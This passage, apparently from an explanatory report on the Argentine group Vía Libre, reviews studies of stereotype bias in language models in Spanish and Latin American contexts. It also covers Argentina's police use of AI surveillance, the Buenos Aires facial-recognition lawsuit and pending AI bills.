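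But many of the associations in LACES aren't prejudices. Food is the largest topic, with 792 associations, while negative traits account for 338, or 7 per cent. A model that links piscola with Chile has correctly identified a Chilean drink. A model that knew little about Latin America would choose "unknown" more often and get a lower, and so better, score. The high scores therefore count against the idea that models know too little about the region. A separate score for the negative traits would be much more useful.

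In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had 23 models write about 650,000 short stories in ten languages, including Spanish, instead of answering fixed questions. The researchers were at Giskard, a company that tests AI, and the École Normale Supérieure in Paris. Each prompt specified one trait of the main character, such as a low income, and a situation, such as a job interview. Three other models then extracted the character's remaining traits. The researchers kept pairs of traits that occurred together at least twice as often as expected and passed a statistical test, and 247 people in Britain rated how harmful these pairs were.

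All 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, produced between 20 and 45 harmful associations each. More capable models did no better. According to Le Jeune and colleagues, 14 of the models disproportionately gave characters from South or Central America only a basic education. That may partly reflect real differences in schooling, but a model that keeps writing such characters still reinforces the stereotype.

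The stereotypes also varied by language. About half of a model's harmful associations appeared in no more than two languages. Those in Spanish and Portuguese overlapped, plausibly because the models set stories in both languages mostly in Latin America. This is the best evidence for HESEIA's premise that a test written for one place will miss prejudices in another. It comes from a team with no connection to Vía Libre.

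Italian and Dutch had the most harmful associations, and the amount of training text in a language made no clear difference, so the study doesn't show that models are worse in Spanish. The Spanish count could be too low, since British raters may miss an insult that any Argentine would notice. Companies have released newer models since the study came out in May.

### Is bias worse in Spanish than in English?

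*SESGO*, a paper from the Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá, the company Quantil and New York University, tested six models with matching questions in Spanish and English. When a question gave too little information to answer, three of the six showed more bias in Spanish. Llama 3.1 8B had a bias score of 0.57 in Spanish and 0.37 in English, where zero is ideal, but GPT-4o mini did slightly better in Spanish. When the question contained the answer, most models did worse in English.

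Most models also did worse on the full set of 4,156 Spanish prompts than on the translated questions alone. This could be because of the topics covered rather than the local material. About a third of the full set concerns migrants, the topic on which the models did worst, and the translated questions leave it out.

A language's average bias score can hide differences between kinds of bias. Ivetta, Maina and Benotti found that Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B preferred stereotyped sentences most strongly in American English and German. In Argentine Spanish, the preference was strongest for sentences about social class, which matches a national survey in which 21 per cent of respondents had experienced discrimination because of poverty. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) compared English, Russian, Spanish and Chinese, and found that language explained about 6 per cent of the variation in measured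 bias, the kind of bias explained 10 per cent, and about 65 per cent remained unexplained.

### Do models treat Latin America and Spain alike?

Sun (2026) looked for a difference within Spanish in *From Language to Country to Valence*, using Reddit posts from communities linked to Mexico and Spain. Six older models averaged 0.329 on the Mexico posts and 0.301 on the Spain posts. But the score measures how consistently a model picks an option across ten tries, whether or not that option is the stereotype. Choosing by coin toss would score 0.246, so the study provides little evidence about prejudice.

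The evidence of a gap in general knowledge is clearer. Karmim, Pino and colleagues (2026), mostly at the French institute Inria and the University of Chile, describe LatamQA in *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation*. It has 23,499 multiple-choice questions about the culture of 20 Latin American countries, based on Wikipedia articles. The questions cover facts such as the origin of a dish or the meaning of a slang word, not stereotypes.

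Every model they tested did better on questions about Spain than on similar ones about Spanish-speaking Latin America. GPT-4.1 mini correctly answered 88.0 per cent of the questions about Spain and 81.5 per cent of those about Latin America. The questions about Spain may have been easier, since they came from different articles. Among Mistral's models the gap shrank with size, from 5.8 points for the small one to 2.2 for the large one.

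## What do they ask of the Argentine state on surveillance and AI law?

Vía Libre has pressed the Argentine state to disclose how its police use AI, show that this use complies with the intelligence and data-protection laws, and accept outside audits. Busaniche has gone further in her own statements, telling the government to stop promoting this kind of surveillance. Their position on a general AI law is much harder to establish.

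### The unit that may foresee disturbances

On 26 July 2024 Patricia Bullrich, then security minister, signed the Ministerio de Seguridad's *Resolución 710/2024* (2024). It created the Unit of Artificial Intelligence Applied to Security (UIAAS), which the ministry's director of cybercrime heads and the federal police and security forces staff. Some of its powers, such as defusing explosives with robots, are uncontroversial. Others are much broader:

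- patrolling open social media, apps, websites and the dark web to investigate crimes and detect serious security risks
- analysing live camera images to spot suspicious activity or identify wanted people by their faces
- applying machine learning to past crime data to predict future crimes
- combining large amounts of data to build profiles of suspects
- analysing social media to detect threats, follow criminal groups or foresee disturbances.

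The resolution doesn't define "disturbance". To predict one, police have to watch people who haven't done anything yet, some of whom may only be planning a march.

Santiago González Bellengeri, the director in charge, defended the unit in La Nación's *Cómo funcionará la plataforma de ciberpatrullaje que anunció Patricia Bullrich*. He said it would use AI to improve existing procedures, and compared online patrolling (*ciberpatrullaje*) to an officer walking the street. If someone offered drugs in a group, police would take the matter to court, and would not look for personal data without a judge's order. Human analysts would consider the context of a post, so one angry sentence would not be enough. The main targets, he said, were human and drug trafficking.

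That is a reasonable defence of a narrow programme, since it would be odd to require a warrant before an officer could read a public advertisement for cocaine. But González Bellengeri also said the unit looks for the crime and not the person, which is hard to reconcile with the power to build profiles of suspects. The ministry had not yet chosen the software or the analysts, so nobody could check his assurances.

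In the same article, the internet policy analyst Javier Pallero rejected the comparison with a street patrol. He argued that watching what people write is more like posting an officer to listen at every café table, because it ties each remark to the person who made it. He thought preventive patrols could be lawful if judges supervised them and police observed only very general terms.

Busaniche offered no such compromise in her quoted remarks. She called the government's security plans disproportionate and illegal, and said they undermine free expression, privacy and the right to hold opinions without being bothered for them. She also said that AI surveillance conflicts with the transparency criminal investigations should have.

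### Seventeen questions for the minister

On 21 August 2024 Vía Libre and six other organisations sent Bullrich a formal request for information, CELS's *Solicitud de acceso a la información pública* (2024). They asked 17 groups of questions and requested answers within 15 working days. The other signatories were CELS, an Argentine human-rights centre; Amnesty International Argentina; Access Now; Democracia en Red; the security institute ILSED; and ODIA, an observatory of technology law.

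Many of the questions were about when the unit may act. The signatories asked whether it would patrol social media as general prevention or only within specific investigations, and which posts it would treat as warning signs. They also pointed out that the national intelligence law forbids the state to gather information on people solely for reasons such as their political opinions or union membership, and that the ministry's existing rules for online patrolling covered only some of these prohibitions.

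Vía Libre and its allies also connected AI with data protection, asking who could access the data, how the ministry would secure it, and whether officials had used the national data-protection agency's guide to impact assessments. An impact assessment is a study, done before a system starts, of whom it could harm and how to prevent that. The signatories also asked who would audit the unit from outside and whether a person would review the software's output.

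One reason they gave was that AI systems work with probabilities, make errors at varying rates and carry strong biases against historically vulnerable groups. This matches Vía Libre's research on language models, but EDIA and HESEIA test only language, so they can't show how biased a crime-prediction program is.

Crime prediction raises a more direct concern, because police records partly reflect where police patrol. Suppose that two neighbourhoods each have 100 drug offences a month, but the first gets three times as many patrols as the second. Police might record 30 offences in the first and 10 in the second. A program trained on those records would rate the first neighbourhood as three times as risky. If police then divided their patrols in that proportion, they would record 30 and 10 again, and the forecast would look correct. The distortion is smaller for crimes that victims usually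 report themselves, such as car theft, because those records depend less on patrols.

The request also cited the European Union's AI Act, which forbids predicting that a person will commit a crime based only on profiling or personality traits. The Act doesn't bind Argentina, but the signatories raised it because the ministry had justified the unit by pointing to practice in other countries, including France. The word "only" makes the European ban fairly narrow, and the ban would not stop police from predicting where crimes will happen.

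The ministry does not appear to have published an answer. Amnesty International later sent its own requests and described the replies in *Estado de vigilancia* (2026), a report on surveillance in Argentina between December 2023 and December 2025. In June 2025 the ministry told Amnesty that it was still drafting the unit's internal rules. In February 2026 it said that four of the five federal forces had no active systems connected with the unit. The UIAAS may therefore have been largely inactive more than 18 months after the resolution, although the ministry's answer left out the Federal Police.

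The ministry refused to answer any of Amnesty's 2025 questions about online patrolling, citing the secrecy of the national intelligence system. This undermines González Bellengeri's defence, since he had told La Nación that such patrols were not intelligence work.

The ministry could say whether it has done an impact assessment, or who audits the unit, without helping traffickers. Police have good reasons to keep some other details secret, because a trafficker who knows which words trigger an alert will avoid them.

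### What the state has authorised and bought since

Amnesty International notes that governments of different parties issued protocols for online patrolling in 2018 and 2020, before President Javier Milei took office, and that the second government repealed its own in 2022. The Milei government restored the practice in May 2024. Its protocol lists crimes such as trafficking and terrorism, then adds any other crime that police can learn of online.

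In June 2025 a decree reforming the Federal Police allowed the force to monitor public social media and websites without a judge's permission. The next month the ministry set rules for undercover agents who use invented identities online. Further decrees in 2024 and 2025 reorganised the intelligence services, created a cyber-intelligence agency and made secrecy the general rule for intelligence work. The last of these decrees also lets intelligence staff detain people in some circumstances, provided they notify the police immediately.

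Congress debated none of these measures. Even some of the government's allies had objected when Bullrich created the UIAAS without a debate in Congress. In El Cronista's *Nuevo cruce del Gobierno con sus aliados por el uso de IA* (2024), the deputy Oscar Agost Carreño said that Congress should debate the use of AI in security and that rules made without that debate hide their purpose.

Amnesty also searched the national procurement website and selected five technologies that the ministry had bought.

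| Purchase | Date | US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Compact drones | August and September 2024 | 551,685 |
| Nosis credit-record service | November 2024 | 17,864 |
| Maltego, for investigating open sources | October 2025 | 239,013 |
| Clearview AI facial recognition | October 2025 | 33,500 |
| Ground stations for drones | December 2025 | 391,325 |

The total is about $1.23 million, a small sum for a national ministry, and three quarters of it went on drones and their ground stations. The Clearview licence was cheap, but it gives access to a face search engine that the company built from photographs on the internet, so a search can return people who have never had contact with the police. The specification for the Maltego purchase required software that could combine more than a hundred sources, map links between people and generate profiles. The directorate that houses the UIAAS took part in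 that purchase.

The ministry's best defence of its facial recognition is that the Federal Police do not scan faces in the street. It told Amnesty that specialists compare images only after an event, with a judge's authorisation and within an open investigation, and that a human expert treats the software's result as just one indicator. A November 2024 protocol sets the procedures. These are real safeguards if police follow them. Amnesty replies that searching recorded images carries the same risks, since police could use it to identify everyone at a protest. The ministry also gave its answer in June 2025, four months before it bought the Clearview licence, so it is weak evidence of how police use that tool.

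Amnesty interviewed 21 journalists, activists, pensioners and young people in Buenos Aires to find out whether surveillance changes behaviour. Some said they now avoid certain protests or censor what they write. The interviews show that the effect exists, but not how common it is, because Amnesty chose people with experience of protest and recruited four of them from its own youth group. Some also feared police violence, which would keep people at home even without cameras.

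### The Buenos Aires facial-recognition case

In 2019 the city of Buenos Aires began using live facial recognition to compare faces from street cameras with a national list of people wanted by the courts. That year police held Guillermo Ibarrola for almost a week because a wanted man had the same name.

ODIA sued the city in 2020, and CELS later joined as a plaintiff. According to the appeals ruling, Cámara de Apelaciones en lo CATyRC's *O.D.I.A. y otros contra GCBA* (2023), Vía Libre asked to take part in 2021 as an *amicus curiae*, an outsider who offers a court arguments without being a party. The trial judge accepted Vía Libre, along with Access Now and the regional group Derechos Digitales. Biometric Update's *Buenos Aires’ controversial facial recognition network remains in limbo* wrongly gives the impression that Vía Libre also started the case.

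Judge Roberto Gallardo ordered the city to suspend the system in April 2022, after police detained a woman who should not have been on the list (La Nación, *La justicia obligó al gobierno porteño a suspender el sistema*, 2022). That month Vía Libre, CELS, ODIA, Amnesty and the civil-rights association ADC asked the city legislature to bring in experts and civil-society groups to work on rules for such technology (ADC, 2022). In July the city's highest court removed Gallardo from the case and upheld the city's appeal against the suspension (La Nación, *Reconocimiento facial*, 2022). But in September the trial court ruled for the plaintiffs, and the system stayed off.

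The city's main argument was public safety. It told the court that police had identified 2,048 people through the system and handed them over to the courts. Milei, who was not yet president, had been sharing posts about the ruling against the system. In El Cronista's *El vicejefe de Gobierno porteño cruzó a Milei*, a city official went further than the city had in court and claimed that the system had caught more than 2,000 murderers and rapists. That can't be true of the whole group, because the city admitted that the list had included minor offences, which it later helped to remove.

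Finding even a few hundred violent fugitives would still be a considerable benefit. But the figures don't show how many the police would have found anyway, and there is no comparison with a similar city that relied on ordinary detective work.

An earlier city document, which CELS cited in court, listed 1,648 people handed over and 141 false positives, people police had stopped although no court wanted them. If the two counts don't overlap, about one stop in 13 was a mistake. The city replied that there had been no false positives since it adjusted the system in September 2019, and that the earlier ones came from errors in the national list, which it didn't control. But according to *Sentencia privacidad* (2022), a summary of the ruling, the trial court held that the system had to be judged as a whole, including the list it depended on.

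The most damaging evidence was about whom the city had searched for. The city had told the court that the system could not recognise anyone outside the list of fugitives. According to Amnesty International, a technical examination then found 15,459 people in the search engine who were not on that list. The city had also requested biometric data from the national identity registry almost ten million times, although the list never held many more than 40,000 names. Some of those requests may have served other investigations, which the city's agreement with the registry allowed, but that doesn't explain why the 15,459 people were in the search engine.

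### Who should audit the system, and how?

At a hearing in February 2024, the court kept the suspension in place and told the city, ODIA, CELS and Vía Libre to agree on a plan and budget for an audit. One proposal was a black-box audit, in which testers feed faces into the software and count its mistakes without seeing how it works. The civil-society groups told the court this was not enough for a critical system run by the state. The city also suggested switching the system on and auditing it in operation. Busaniche, who attended, said the suspension prevented this until the legally required controls existed. "The big problem is who does the audit and how," she told Biometric Update.

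A black-box test is still useful, and EDIA lets outsiders examine a language model in much the same way. But it would have missed the worst problems in the facial-recognition case. Ibarrola went to jail because of a name on a list, and software that matched every face perfectly would still have flagged the 15,459 people wrongly loaded into it. To find such faults, auditors need the search logs and the court orders behind each name.

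The city had bought 300 licences to use the software but did not own it, and also said that the developer would not reveal the source code. Fundación Vía Libre began by campaigning for free software, so it has reason to object to police buying a system that the state can't inspect. But the logs would probably be more useful than the code for detecting misuse.

The system was still suspended when Amnesty published its report in August 2026. Vía Libre helped plan an audit, but that doesn't prove it would accept the system after a good result. Some of its allies clearly would not. Amnesty wants a ban on facial recognition for mass surveillance, and so does Carolina Martínez Elebi, who co-wrote a report by Al Sur, a consortium of eleven Latin American organisations. Martínez Elebi argued in *Reconocimiento facial* (Brodersen 2025) that police can find fugitives through targeted investigation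 and ordinary cameras, without identifying everyone who walks past.

The lawsuit hasn't stopped other authorities from adopting facial recognition. Al Sur counted six active schemes in Argentina, up from four in 2021, and new projects were advancing in Santa Fe, Mendoza and Quilmes.

### Dozens of bills and no general AI law

*Marcos regulatorios de la IA* (Guilera, Pomares and colleagues, 2025) analysed 43 AI bills then before Congress. Legislators filed more in 2026, including new proposals for a general framework, but none of the general bills appears to have become law. Police use of AI therefore still depends mainly on ministerial resolutions and decrees, along with the older intelligence and data-protection laws.

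Some bills in the Cámara de Diputados would set general rules to protect rights. An early example, *Marco legal para la regulación del desarrollo y uso* (2023), covers privacy, safety and transparency but also aims to encourage innovation. Others combine duties with support for industry. *Responsabilidad algorítmica y promoción de la robótica, algoritmos verdes e inteligencia artificial* (2024) would create a register of significant risks and promote AI in small firms. *Ley Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial Soberana* would add state supervision and aims to build up Argentina's own technology. Another bill focuses on incentives for companies and public services that use AI productively.

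The proposal closest to Vía Libre's work on surveillance is a Cámara de Diputados (2025) bill on police facial recognition. It provides for independent audits of accuracy, bias and legal compliance, and would apply to the companies that supply the technology. But it would cover provinces and the city of Buenos Aires only if they opted in, and provinces or municipalities run most of the schemes that Al Sur named.

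No public statement by Vía Libre for or against any of these bills has surfaced, nor has any testimony to Congress about them, though the foundation may well have commented. *Regulacion de la IA en Argentina 2025* (2025), by DataGénero, another Argentine organisation, goes through the bills one at a time and flags possible problems. At a hearing in August 2024, Carrasco (2024), of the group Privaia, told deputies that weak data protection left Argentines exposed while a large technology company appeared to be training AI on their data. Laura Alonso Alemany, who helped to create EDIA, called for "regulation in context" at an event in the Chamber of Deputies, according to La Voz's *Se realizó en Diputados una jornada sobre inteligencia artificial*. She appeared as a researcher from the National University of Córdoba, so her remark isn't evidence of Vía Libre's policy.

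### Would regulation drive investment away?

The Milei government argues that light regulation will attract AI companies. In El Cronista's *Milei busca convertir a Argentina en un polo de IA*, Demian Reidel, then head of the president's council of economic advisers, presented Argentina as insurance against stricter rules in the United States and Europe, and said it could become the world's fourth AI centre. The argument has some force because complying with a complicated law costs small firms proportionally more than large ones, and a company that can choose between countries may avoid the extra work. But Reidel was making a forecast, and companies also choose locations for their electricity, skilled workers and economic stability.

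El Cronista's *Por qué la falta de regulaciones en Argentina puede bloquear el acceso* reports that a computer scientist from the Fundación Sadosky argued the opposite at a congressional hearing on 18 bills, saying that Argentina could not export AI without rules at home. This is too strong as a general claim, because an Argentine company can follow European rules for its European customers regardless of Argentine law. A domestic law would help exporters mainly if foreign buyers or trade agreements recognised it.

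Neither argument applies much to what Vía Libre has asked for so far. Its documented demands mostly concern what the police may do, and a company deciding where to build a data centre has little reason to care whether the ministry publishes an impact assessment or lets outsiders read its search logs. Vía Libre's position would conflict more seriously with investment if it supported broad duties for everyone who develops AI, but its public record doesn't show whether it does.
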